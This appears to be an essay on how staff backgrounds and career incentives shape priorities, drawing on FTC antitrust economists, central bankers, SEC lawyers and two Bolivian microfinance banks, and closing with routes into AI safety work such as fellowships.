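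They used this influence partly to start cases. Pautler credits H. Michael Mann, who directed the Bureau of Economics in the early 1970s, with overseeing the start of many of the cases against industries that a few firms dominated. Economists also played a large part in a case against Xerox, which ended in 1975 with an order that Xerox license some of its photocopier patents free of charge. Most of the big cases ended without a victory for the commission.

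During the 1980s economists became more powerful and the commission brought fewer such cases. James Miller, an economist, became chairman in 1981, and lawyers took courses in antitrust economics. Eisner argues in *Antitrust and the Triumph of Economics* (1991) that President Reagan's administration extended an existing trend, because changes in organisation and procedure before the 1980 election had turned economists from support staff into decision makers. In a passage that Pautler quotes, Eisner writes that economic analysis then "became paramount", as officials stopped proposals without economic merit before they reached the commissioners.

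Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022), in *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement in the United States*, give the average number of complaints that the commission filed each year:

| Kind of case | 1961–80 | 1981–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson-Patman (price discrimination) | 19 | 0.3 |
| Vertical restraints (terms that a supplier imposes on its dealers, for example) | 3.5 | 0.85 |
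| Monopolisation | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal restraints (agreements between competitors) | 1.9 | 7.1 |

These counts give the oil case the same weight as a dispute over one supplier's discounts, so they understate how much effort went into structural cases in the 1970s.

Economists' influence grew in both decades, but they used it first to bring large cases and later to stop them. Mueller, Mann and others who ran the Bureau of Economics in the 1960s and early 1970s had learned that industries with few firms tend to compete weakly. During the 1970s academic economists began to question that view, and many stopped trusting the accounting figures that had supported it. A person's profession is therefore not enough to predict which cases they will favour, because what the profession teaches can change within a decade. Headcount would also have been a misleading measure of economists' influence,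 because the bureau lost about 115 full-time posts in the 1980s, just as economic analysis came to dominate the choice of cases.

### Leaders, Congress, courts and ideas

Changes of leadership explain much of this history. Pautler writes that the Bureau of Economics' only power is to persuade, and quotes Katzmann's observation that managers in the Bureau of Competition paid little attention to economists until the commissioners did. In the oil case, for example, Darius Gaskins, then the chief economist, brought in a large team of specialists in 1977. They concluded that regulation caused most of the industry's correctable problems and that the commission should drop the case. The head of the Bureau of Competition suppressed their report, and the case went on for several more years.

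The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), co-written by former chairman Timothy Muris, attributes the ambitious programme of the 1970s to new leaders and a helpful Supreme Court decision. But new leaders also replaced staff, and Weinberger's dismissals changed the commission's leadership and staff at the same time. The best evidence that economists had an effect of their own comes from Coate's studies of merger cases since the early 1980s, which Pautler cites. These studies found that the bureau's economists had some influence on the commission's decisions, beyond the general influence of economics on antitrust.

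Congress also had ways to steer the commission. Wilson had argued that regulators "operate with substantial autonomy", partly because Congress seldom held hearings about them. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that hearings would also be rare if agencies already did what Congress wanted. They compared the commission's cases from 1964 to 1976 with a liberal campaign group's ratings of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a new law on consumer credit and a smaller share under Robinson-Patman.

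This is suggestive, but it covers only 13 years, and the commission's leaders and staff also changed in that time. Congress was also divided. In the mid-1970s lawyers who specialised in Robinson-Patman cases complained to sympathetic members, and a House committee held hearings on the economists' hostility to the Act. The economists presented evidence that enforcement mainly harmed the small firms it was supposed to protect, and the decline continued.

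Court rulings changed which cases the commission could win. Until the 1960s, an old Supreme Court decision suggested that it could not break up companies, so it had little reason to bring structural cases. In 1977 the Court abandoned a rigid rule against certain restrictions that manufacturers placed on retailers. Lawyers increasingly had to show that a practice probably harmed consumers, which made economists more useful to them. But Robinson-Patman cases had begun to decline in the late 1960s, before that ruling and while economists had almost no say in choosing such cases. Economists therefore probably did not start the decline, though they may have helped to finish it.

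Eisner gives more weight to changes in academic economics in the 1960s and 1970s, which then spread to the agencies. New recruits may have brought these ideas, but existing staff and judges could also read the same articles. A comparison with the Department of Justice helps a little. Lancieri and colleagues cite a count of at least 221 cases there about monopolisation, exclusionary practices and vertical restrictions between 1955 and 1979, and only 22 between 1980 and 1997. Since both agencies moved the same way, something they shared probably mattered more than the commission's particular mix of staff. The shared cause could still have been staffing, because the department set up its own economics office in 1973, but the two agencies also shared the courts and a president who appointed their leaders.

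Recent scholars put less emphasis on ideas. Lancieri and colleagues conclude that unelected regulators and judges brought about the decline in enforcement without public support, and that academic ideas mattered mainly where they suited big business. They note that later economists challenged the case for weak enforcement without reversing the policy. They also found that after the mid-1970s more heads of the antitrust agencies went on to work for large companies or their law firms, though the timing alone cannot show that the prospect of such jobs influenced their decisions. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that lobbying reduced enforcement. Foster (2019) compares the United States with the European Union and emphasises that American regulators have less discretion, which ties their enforcement to elections and judicial opinion.

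Under President Biden, the commission's leaders revived Robinson-Patman enforcement, decades after the commission's economists had helped end it. According to a hostile column in PYMNTS (2024), many attorneys and economists left because they had lost confidence in the agency's mission. If that is right, the change in priorities caused the departures.

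## Career backgrounds of central bankers and securities regulators

Central banks are easier to study than the Federal Trade Commission because one result of their work, inflation, is measured. Researchers studying the commission have to work out from case files and memoirs what its staff were trying to achieve. Central banks set interest rates, and higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows the rise in prices but tends to put people out of work for a while. Almost every country publishes its inflation rate, and central bankers are prominent enough for their careers to be traced. Researchers can therefore compare people who held the same job with different backgrounds, across many countries and several decades.

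Central banks also have similar official goals, which usually centre on stable prices but leave officials much to decide. The political scientist Christopher Adolph begins *The politics of central banker appointment* (2013) by quoting Wim Duisenberg, president of the European Central Bank, who told the European Parliament that the treaty required the bank to keep prices stable but did not define price stability. Duisenberg added, "We did that ourselves you might say." Even with a definition, officials must decide how much unemployment to accept to bring inflation down a year sooner.

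### Former bankers and former civil servants

Many governments made their central banks independent because a government facing a close vote is tempted to cut interest rates to create a brief boom. Businesses and workers come to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra growth. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed letting an independent official who dislikes inflation more than most people do set interest rates instead.

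In *Paper Autonomy, Private Ambition* (2003), Adolph objected that researchers had measured central banks' independence but assumed that central bankers dislike inflation. Independence lets officials act on their preferences, whatever those are. Laws that order a central bank to keep prices stable do not guarantee low inflation either. Adolph cites research that found no added effect of such orders on inflation.

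Adolph studied central bankers in twenty rich democracies over fifty years and found that inflation was lower under officials who had worked in private finance and higher under former civil servants. Careers seemed to affect inflation about as much as the central bank's legal independence did, on standard measures. Independence is a weak benchmark, though, because Adolph also reports that even the best measures of it fail to explain inflation once researchers allow for other plausible causes.

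In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, Adolph (2013) extended the analysis to dozens of central banks in developed and developing countries. A later essay, *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, summarises the results. Boards with many former financiers delivered lower inflation and, in economies with weak labour movements such as Britain and the United States, higher unemployment. Boards with many veterans of other public agencies tended to do the opposite. The higher unemployment suggests that former financiers weighed the two harms differently rather than simply being better at the job, since better central bankers should have been able to lower inflation without putting more people out of work.

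Göhlmann and Vaubel (2005), in *The Educational and Professional Background of Central Bankers*, considered both education and occupation and found that former central bank staff preferred lower inflation than former politicians did. Adolph had also separated former central bank and finance ministry staff from other civil servants, reasoning that their expertise and contacts with bankers were likely to give them distinct views.

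The votes of individual officials are better evidence of what they wanted than a country's inflation, which depends on much besides its central bank. Adolph cites work by Havrilesky and Gildea (1991), which found that members of the committee that sets US interest rates were more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy the more years they had spent in finance. Economic conditions cannot explain why one member wants higher rates than the others, because everyone at a meeting faces the same economy.

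Central bankers' backgrounds also correlate with how they regulate the financial industry. In a 2018 working paper, Wirsching traced the careers of over 400 finance ministers and heads of central banks in 32 OECD countries from 1973 to 2005. Governors who had worked in finance deregulated significantly more than those who had not. *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* reports the same pattern and adds that governors who had worked at the International Monetary Fund also deregulated more, while those who had worked at the United Nations or the Bank for International Settlements deregulated less. The Fund and the Bank for International Settlements both employ many economists, so profession alone probably does not explain why their former staff differed. What people learned at an employer, or why they chose it, may matter more.

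Officials' experience outside work can also affect their decisions. For *The life experience of central bankers and monetary policy decisions*, Madeira (2025) collected biographies of governors and board members in over 200 countries, then used a model to estimate the growth and inflation that each person would forecast if they had learned from the economic conditions of their lifetime. Someone who had lived through rapid inflation would expect more of it than a colleague who had not. These personal forecasts helped predict the interest rates that central banks set, even after Madeira allowed for current conditions with a Taylor rule, a formula that relates interest rates to inflation and output. Personal experience mattered less in advanced economies, perhaps because central banks there have more research staff and more settled procedures. It also mattered less for officials who had worked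 at a treasury.

### Beliefs from past jobs and incentives from hoped-for jobs

A former banker might keep inflation low because years in banking taught them to see it as the main danger. They might also do it because they hope to return to banking and want to please future employers. Adolph calls such employers "shadow principals" because they can influence an official without formal authority.

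Governments can also be shadow principals. A civil servant on a central bank's board may hope for a senior government post, which ministers can offer to someone who keeps the economy growing before an election. Such rewards can be very valuable. In Japan, the lower house of parliament contained an average of 51 former bureaucrats between 1949 and 1980, and bureaucrats rarely stood for the opposition.

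American central bankers also seem to think about their next job. Between 1950 and 2000, the median Federal Reserve governor served only 5.2 years of a fourteen-year term. Robert Holland, who left after three years, complained that the salary would not cover the family's tuition bills.

The right policy depends on whether staff are influenced by their beliefs or their incentives. Banning a regulator's staff from joining the industry for five years after they leave weakens their career incentives but does not change what they already believe. If beliefs are the cause, the regulator would have to hire different people.

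*Central banker careers and inflation in industrial democracies* (Adolph 2013) shows that earlier work in a sector strongly predicts a return to it after the central bank. A record of past jobs therefore captures both beliefs and incentives. Using later jobs instead would not separate the two, because officials may hope for a post that they never get. Wirsching attributes deregulation by governors who had worked in finance to socialisation, but these governors may also have been the most likely to want another job in finance.

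Researchers can better separate the effects of beliefs and career incentives by studying officials who have no next job to worry about. Justices of the US Supreme Court are close to this, since they seldom want another post, so career incentives can hardly explain a link between their earlier jobs and their views. Adolph cites a study by Tate and Handberg (1991), which found that justices who had been prosecutors were more conservative about civil liberties, even after allowing for their party and the ideology of the president who appointed them.

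Timing can also help distinguish incentives from beliefs, because beliefs formed over twenty years should not change in someone's last few months in a post. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) describe research on credit-rating analysts who went to work for a company they had rated. Those analysts tended to be tough raters until their last year at the agency, and such a late change looks like a response to an incentive.

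Adolph examined how the effect of central bankers' careers varied with circumstances and concluded that beliefs and incentives probably both contribute. The evidence on beliefs is indirect. In 2003 Adolph knew of no systematic survey of private bankers' attitudes to inflation, despite their reputation for fearing it. People who already worry about inflation may also be drawn to banking, and wealthy bankers have savings that inflation would erode. The origin of the belief matters little for predicting what a new recruit will do, because the recruit already holds it on arrival.

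### Tough enforcement before a move to industry

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it oversees. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), some economists, legal scholars and politicians blamed it after the 2008 financial crisis for distorting regulation in favour of banks. Others thought it helped agencies attract skilled people.

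The hope of a later job at a company or law firm can make regulators more lenient or stricter, depending on what the employer wants. The usual suspicion is that they go easy on firms that might hire them, which economists call rent-seeking. This may help their prospects if a firm wants influence over the regulator and prefers someone who was friendly and made useful contacts. But if the firm wants expertise, it will look for someone who knows the rules thoroughly and has won difficult cases. Officials can best show this by enforcing the rules hard, an idea economists call the human capital hypothesis.

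deHaan and colleagues tested both ideas at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on company accounts and the trading of shares. They identified 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and then traced where each lawyer went. By 2011, 58 per cent were still at the SEC, 31 per cent had joined private law firms and 11 per cent had gone elsewhere.

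Because 93 per cent of the cases ended in settlements, the share of cases won would have been a poor measure of the lawyers' toughness. The researchers instead looked at the damages collected, whether the Department of Justice also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. Lawyers who later joined law firms won higher damages than their colleagues in cases where there were any, but did not differ from them on the other two measures.

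The differences were clearer when deHaan and colleagues considered which firms the lawyers had joined, counting how many times each firm had defended a client in the sample. Each additional case the future employer had defended was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Firms that often face the SEC have the most use for a lawyer who knows how it builds a case. They may also have little reason to resent tough prosecutors, who bring them clients.

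Better lawyers might both get tougher results and receive more job offers. The researchers controlled for each lawyer's experience and whether they had attended an Ivy League law school, and modelled who was likely to leave, and the results held. They also argue that if ability were the whole explanation, everyone who left for a good job should have had tougher results, not only those who joined specialist firms. This argument is not conclusive, because specialist firms may be the best judges of who is good at this kind of case. If ability is the explanation, the prospect of a job did not change how tough these lawyers were.

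Some results fit the suspicion of leniency. Among lawyers who went to specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures for those based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials. It was also weaker for those whose future employer already had many former SEC staff. Both groups may have had more to gain from contacts.

The researchers also looked at 195 lawyer-case pairs for which they knew the lawyer's work before joining the SEC. Lawyers from private firms were neither systematically tougher nor more lenient than the rest. Past jobs therefore seem to have mattered less here than at central banks. The sample was small, but the work also differs. Trial lawyers receive cases that someone has already decided are worth bringing, whereas central bankers have to choose between inflation and unemployment at every meeting.

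The study's main weakness as evidence about priorities is that it covers only cases in which the SEC had filed charges. The SEC does not name people it investigates but does not charge, so the study could miss leniency in the decision not to sue. The choice of cases was also what lawyers and economists fought over at the Federal Trade Commission. deHaan and colleagues tried to check for such leniency by looking at heavily publicised cases, where the SEC would have found it hard not to bring charges. They found no difference in outcomes, but the test is indirect.

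The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gives examples of what such a study could miss. *Revolving Regulators*, by POGO, reports that the SEC's inspector general identified cases in which the revolving door appeared to help stave off enforcement or other oversight, including cases involving the investment bank Bear Stearns and Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. In *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, the group argues that subtle effects may not show up in statistics. POGO's examples are compatible with the average result, since most lawyers could be tough while a few did serious damage. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive.

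Contacts may matter more in the SEC's routine work than in court. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the SEC reviews each company's filings at least once every three years and writes to the company when it wants better disclosure. The company can then negotiate, for instance to revise future filings instead of correcting old ones, and its lawyers may be former SEC staff. Results for trial lawyers are weak evidence about these negotiations.

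Evidence from banking also counts against the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, compared moves into and out of US bank regulation with enforcement in different states. More people joined regulators when enforcement was intense, and more people left too, though the outflow was much smaller. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect more departures when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which people learn the rules at a regulator and banks value that knowledge most when enforcement is strict.

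The staff flows do not show how individual officials treated individual banks. They also varied with local banks' profits and failures. A run of failures could lead to both stricter enforcement and more hiring, even if no one changed their behaviour to get a job.

The same research found that regulators were losing people faster. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. That works out at annual losses of about 4 and 14 per cent. The later group joined during a financial crisis, so its departure rate may be unusual. The most educated staff tended to leave soonest, and the researchers warn that restricting moves to industry could make such people even harder to recruit.

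The closest parallel in AI safety is a model tester at a government institute who hopes to work for a frontier developer. If developers want people who can find dangerous flaws, that hope gives the tester a reason to test harder. It may also draw the tester towards the flaws that developers most want to fix, and a study of how tough testers were would not detect this shift.

### When governments choose people for their views

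A government that wants low inflation may appoint a former banker to the central bank because it expects a former banker to keep inflation low. In that case, the appointee's background partly reflects what the government wanted.

Comparing average inflation under central bankers with different backgrounds can mislead, as an invented example shows. Ten governments want low inflation and restrain their spending, so inflation is 3 per cent whoever runs the central bank. Eight of them appoint former bankers. Ten other governments care more about growth and spend freely, so inflation is 6 per cent whoever runs the central bank. Two of them appoint former bankers. Average inflation is then 3.6 per cent under the former bankers and 5.4 per cent under everyone else, although the choice of central banker has made no difference. A researcher could discover this only by comparing governments with the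 same aims.

Governments do, at least to some extent, choose central bankers who share their political aims. Adolph notes that studies of partisan appointments, mainly in the United States, generally find that more conservative parties appoint central bankers who are tougher on inflation. In the 2013 book, Adolph argues that governments use both appointment and reappointment to influence legally independent central banks. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) point out that economists have seldom asked whether politicians who mainly want re-election have any reason to appoint people who are tough on inflation. If many have no such reason, confusing the effect of background with that of political aims could make background seem either more or less important than it is.

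Studies of other regulators have the same difficulty. deHaan and colleagues describe two older studies of the US Federal Communications Commission that found commissioners with industry experience were more supportive of the industry's interests. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó objected that the effect of their careers was hard to separate from the effect of their political affiliation.

Researchers have only partly dealt with this problem. Comparing votes within one committee removes differences in the economy, but different presidents may have appointed the members. Tate and Handberg's study of judges goes further by controlling for the appointing president's ideology. Madeira's measure, the inflation someone lived through, also has an advantage, because governments probably pay less attention to it than to where the person worked. They may well still choose people whose views they know, though.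 *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* includes the caveat: "Lacking a natural experiment, we cannot assert causality."

Officials who outlast the government that appointed them would provide a better test of whether policy reflects their own views or the government's. If a former banker kept policy tight after a new government with different aims took office, the banker's own views would be the more likely explanation. Long fixed terms should produce many such cases, but there are fewer when officials leave early, as has happened at the Federal Reserve.

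Even if the government's aims came first, it may still have needed those particular appointees to achieve them. But Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that a government doesn't need to find a central banker who is unusually willing to give up output to reduce inflation, because it can tell a responsible official to act as if they were more willing. Adolph replied that central bankers know more about the economy than the politicians who oversee them, that their instructions leave a lot of room for interpretation, and that people cannot easily set aside what their careers have taught them.

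If Adolph is right, governments choose central bankers by background partly because instructions alone do not work well. Appointments would then be one way a government gives orders, so staffing and political direction would not be rival explanations. The same could apply to AI bodies whose leaders are chosen politically, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

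## Two Bolivian microfinance banks with different hiring policies

In the early 1990s almost nobody in Bolivia had worked in commercial microfinance, which means making very small loans, at a profit, to people too poor to interest ordinary banks. A microfinance bank therefore couldn't draw on a pool of experienced people, as a government that wants low inflation can when it puts a former banker in charge of the central bank. Two Bolivian lenders dealt with this differently. Banco Solidario (BancoSol) hired people with experience in either social work or banking, while Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes hired graduates with almost no work experience and trained them.

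*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared the two banks. A hybrid organisation combines aims that usually belong to different kinds of organisation, in this case a charity and a bank. Battilana and Dorado concluded that a new kind of hybrid lasts only if its staff share an identity that balances the two aims. Otherwise, staff form camps and the tension between the aims can become unmanageable. Hiring and socialisation were the crucial early means of creating that identity, but there were limits to how far they could reduce the tension.

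### A job without a profession

BancoSol grew out of PRODEM, a charity that lent to "solidarity groups", whose members guaranteed one another's loans. By 1991 PRODEM was covering its costs, but demand for loans was growing faster than its funds. *Banco Solidario S.A.* (Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri, 2016) explains that a charity could not legally take deposits or borrow on the money market. PRODEM's board therefore created a commercial bank, which opened in La Paz in February 1992.

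BancoSol's average loan that year was $326, while other commercial banks lent at least $5,000. Its customers had no collateral or financial records. The bank's credit advisers went round neighbourhoods to find borrowers, and met each group every week. Payments were due on Mondays, and on Tuesdays the advisers visited the groups that had not paid. They had to win customers' trust, as a social worker might, and judge whether they would repay, as a banker might. Ruvinsky remarks in *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* that radical social workers had not expected to work in a bank, nor bankers to hold meetings in a crowded market.

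A new AI safety organisation has a similar problem. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes knowledge of both biology and AI models, and few people have spent years on both. The organisation can hire biologists and machine-learning engineers and hope they learn from each other, or hire people early in their careers and teach them the whole job. Fellowships now provide some of that training.

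### The two policies

About half of PRODEM's staff moved to BancoSol, which also recruited people from business. The bank planned to train everyone to work towards common goals. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". Most of the credit advisers had degrees in social science, according to Caballero and colleagues, so the former bankers probably worked mostly in other jobs. If so, arguments between the professions would often have divided departments too.

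Los Andes opened in July 1995, three years after BancoSol, and took over the loans and lending methods of another charity. It had learned from BancoSol's troubles, according to a 2012 Stanford Social Innovation Review article that Battilana co-wrote. Its managers looked for university graduates who had never worked in banking or social work, and trained them as microfinance loan officers committed to both the social mission and efficient lending.

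Los Andes also organised the work so that its staff had less reason to split into opposing groups. *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) describes how the same employees and units handled both the social and the commercial side. Loan officers' pay depended on the number and quality of their loans, and the quality measures were meant to keep the social mission first.

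### Conflict and business results

BancoSol's training did not work as Otero had hoped. Former social workers emphasised getting credit to poor entrepreneurs, while former bankers emphasised repayment and profit. According to the *Review* article, the two groups resented each other and fought so constantly that the bank could hardly operate. Los Andes grew slowly at first because it had to train its recruits, but the article describes its approach as more sustainable.

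The conflict at BancoSol did less visible damage than the article's description of a bank that could hardly operate would suggest. Caballero and colleagues report that its lending grew by close to 40 per cent a year from 1992 to 1997, which would multiply it more than fivefold, and that it opened 24 branches between 1993 and 1995. They describe those years as a great financial success. The worst of the conflict may have been brief, or demand may have been strong enough for even a divided bank to grow.

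The serious business trouble came later and had other causes. Between 1996 and 1998, consumer lenders entered the market. Their agents earned commission for lending more, and they offered small entrepreneurs larger loans than the borrowers could afford. Bolivia's economy then slowed, and borrowers formed associations that marched and set up blockades to pressure lenders. The table uses figures from Caballero and colleagues to compare BancoSol with Bolivia's private financial funds, a class of regulated lender that included Los Andes.

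| Year | Loans in arrears: BancoSol | Loans in arrears: private funds | Loans in arrears: other banks | Return on equity: BancoSol | Return on equity: private funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 9.0% | not available |
| 2000 | 12.3% | 9.1% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 2001 | 14.7% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2002 | 9.5% | 7.2% | 17.9% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| 2003 | 6.8% | 4.8% | 17.1% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
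| 2004 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 14.5% | 20.9% | 15.8% |

BancoSol had more bad loans than the private funds every year, as one would expect if its staff worked together less well. But arrears peaked in 2001 for both, and by 2003 BancoSol was more profitable than the funds. The recession and the earlier overlending probably explain most of the pattern. The funds also included several lenders besides Los Andes, among them PRODEM, which had founded BancoSol and later competed with it.

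BancoSol's workforce fell by a fifth, from 629 in 1999 to 503 in 2002. These totals give only the net change, not the number of people who resigned or whether social workers left more often than bankers.

### New priorities, then new recruits

By 2000 BancoSol's directors were divided about whom the bank should serve. Some new shareholders, attracted by the bank's high returns, wanted to move up to small and medium-sized companies. Other investors wanted to keep serving the poorer customers and offer them more products. A third group, led by activists in middle management, wanted to keep PRODEM's original formula, but the board did not support them.

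The activists had a better case than it first appeared from the figures on overdue loans. BancoSol had introduced loans to individuals only in July 1999, so most had not had time to go bad by late 1999, when only 2.9 per cent were overdue, against 9 per cent of its loans to solidarity groups. Many of the individual loans soon went bad. Kurt Koenigsfest, who became chief executive in April 2000, said that most credit advisers did not know how to judge whether an individual customer could repay. Under the old system they had relied on the group's guarantee.

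In July 2001 the board chose to keep serving very small businesses and to give up some short-term profit for long-term solvency. The bank tightened its credit rules and added products such as housing loans. It then began requiring new credit advisers to have a degree in management, economics, commercial engineering or finance, and at least a year's relevant experience. According to Caballero and colleagues, the new products and credit rules led to these requirements, so the change in priorities caused the change in recruits.

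BancoSol's new profile required a year's experience, whereas Los Andes preferred recruits with none. This also complicates the *Review* article's claim that BancoSol later moved closer to Los Andes' approach to hiring and socialisation. The article may describe a different period, or the banks may have become similar in that each now hired one kind of recruit, so there were no longer two professions in conflict. If so, similar backgrounds may matter more than inexperience for preventing conflict among staff.

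### What experience brings and what training can replace

Experienced recruits arrive with a settled idea of what the work is for. If a market trader misses two payments because a child is ill, a former social worker may see a customer who needs more time, while a former banker may see a loan going bad. Each has handled hundreds of such cases and has good reason to trust their own judgement. A two-week course is unlikely to change it, especially when colleagues from the same profession agree.

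Graduates in their first job have no habits from an earlier employer to give up. Majid El Jarroudi, co-founder of a French non-profit that hires in the same way, told the *Review* that junior people "have no preconceptions as to what the job entails". But they cannot yet do the job, and someone has to teach them. Los Andes could accept slow growth for a time, but an AI safety team that has to test a new model next month may not be able to.

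Training novices also gives more influence to whoever designs the training. If the founders of a safety team believe that loss of control is the main danger, their trainees will probably learn to think so too. The team may then keep its priorities as it grows rapidly, but its newest members will find it hard to notice if the founders are wrong, because they have less experience to compare with what their managers tell them and because those managers decide whether they have learned the job. BancoSol's activists lost their argument, but they were able to make it because they had known another way of lending. In March's simulation, an organisation stopped learning once its members had all adopted its beliefs.

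Every adult recruit has some preconceptions. Los Andes' graduates had already chosen what to study, and some of them presumably chose the bank because they cared about poverty. An AI safety organisation that hires new computer science graduates also gets people who already know one field much better than others.

### How much two banks can establish

The comparison supports the claim that a mixed workforce can divide along professional lines even when managers foresee the danger and train staff to avoid it. It is much weaker evidence that Los Andes was harmonious because it hired inexperienced staff. The two banks also differed in organisation, pay systems and growth rates, any of which could have made a difference. BancoSol was taking on recruits while opening branches across the country, and rapid growth makes it harder to socialise recruits of any background.

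Pay is a particularly plausible alternative explanation. The consumer lenders whose agents earned commission for lending more ended up with customers who could not repay, and the commission seems enough to explain that without the agents' professional backgrounds. Los Andes' loan officers had a financial reason to care about the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. Graduates paid on the consumer lenders' terms might have behaved much like those lenders' agents.

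The two cases are also not independent. Los Andes' managers knew what had gone wrong at BancoSol, and part of their advantage may have come from that knowledge. Having seen the quarrels at BancoSol, they might also have managed a mixed staff better.

Later events do not clearly favour one policy. By mid-2005 Los Andes belonged to ProCredit, an international banking group, and employed close to 800 people. It still made loans of $50, but it also lent up to $750,000 to small and medium-sized companies. Training staff in a dual mission evidently did not stop the bank from adding much larger customers, though this doesn't prove that it had neglected poorer ones. BancoSol survived its conflict and, according to GABV's *BancoSol certified Top Employer 2026 for second consecutive year* (2026), now has more than 4,400 employees, the most in Bolivia's private financial sector.

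Kent and Dacin argue in *Bankers at the Gate* that commercial banking's way of thinking increasingly displaced the aim of relieving poverty across microfinance, and that this can happen without anyone intending it. Pressure on the whole field would affect lenders with quite different hiring policies.

### Other ways to hold two missions together

Research on other hybrids has found that specialists can work together without becoming alike. Battilana and three colleagues studied French companies that hire long-term unemployed people, sell what they produce and prepare them for other jobs. Staff disagree about how the trainees should spend their time, because hours spent with a social worker don't bring in revenue as production work does. Using data from 2003 to 2007, the researchers found that companies could do well both socially and financially while keeping social workers and production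 supervisors in separate groups. The successful companies also had "spaces of negotiation", where the two groups met and discussed each trade-off until they agreed.

The French companies substantially qualify the Bolivian comparison. They let people keep their professions but gave them a way to settle disputes, whereas BancoSol tried to turn members of each profession into members of the other. An AI safety organisation could take the French approach with its security engineers and loss-of-control researchers, for example by having them decide together which tests to run when computing time is short.

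Battilana also cites a 2014 study by Besharov of an American natural-foods retailer, which employed both "idealists" and "capitalists" on the shop floor. Managers who already valued both groups' aims eased the tension between them, and the company favoured such people for promotion. A few such managers may be easier to find than a whole workforce that values both aims, and managers have more influence over priorities than junior staff do.

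A Cambodian business called Digital Divide Data relied partly on measurement, setting separate social and commercial targets and appointing a full-time director to monitor the social ones. At one point board members realised from the figures that the business had missed its social goals, and paid them renewed attention. Smith and Besharov, who studied its first ten years, treat such arrangements as guardrails against drift. Such measures can work whatever the staff's backgrounds, provided someone with authority acts on the figures.

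Socialisation may not permanently fix the balance a recruit strikes between social and financial goals, either. Otiti, Godfroid and Mersland followed 165 loan officers at a microfinance bank in Ecuador, with 1,597 quarterly observations. They found a trade-off between social and financial results for individual officers, which varied with how long the officer had worked there.

Studies of surviving organisations can also make their methods look more effective than they are. *The Failure of Hybrid Organizations* examines a microfinance organisation that collapsed, and finds that it had adapted in much the same ways as successful hybrids and that some of those adaptations contributed to its failure. Other lenders may have trained novices as carefully as Los Andes did and still closed, but a comparison of two survivors would leave them out.

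## Training programmes and the backgrounds of AI safety staff

Los Andes trained its own novices, but AI safety organisations can leave part of that work to fellowships, which are usually paid placements of a few months in which people do research under an experienced mentor. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Whoever chooses the fellows therefore influences who works at many organisations.

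### Routes into the field

People often start in AI safety by taking a course. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, offers a free 30-hour course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can).

Would-be researchers then tend to apply for fellowships. MATS, one of the best known, runs programmes in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's programme was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The groups offering projects included Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit. Żurek spent six months in the San Francisco Bay Area on the fieldbuilding track of the Astra Fellowship, which is run from the Constellation research centre. Fieldbuilding is the work of attracting, training and connecting people.

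Companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months, and mentors present the project ideas. In *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, Anthropic reports that more than 40 per cent of the first cohort later joined the company full-time. The fellowship therefore serves partly as a long job interview in which fellows work on problems that suit the company's priorities. OpenAI began a pilot fellowship in September 2026. Its priority areas include ethics and privacy as well as severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents, so it may attract people from a wider range of fields.

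Żurek also found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance work, and guessed that they produce hundreds of graduates a year. Doctoral programmes overlap with all these routes. Pivotal, a fellowship, reports that some of its 129 alumni went on to doctorates at universities such as Oxford and Stanford. Others take the doctorate first; one fellow listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* already had a doctorate in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems follow human intentions, and had completed two other fellowships. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists a former Google software engineer and a physicist who had spent ten years as an investigative journalist.

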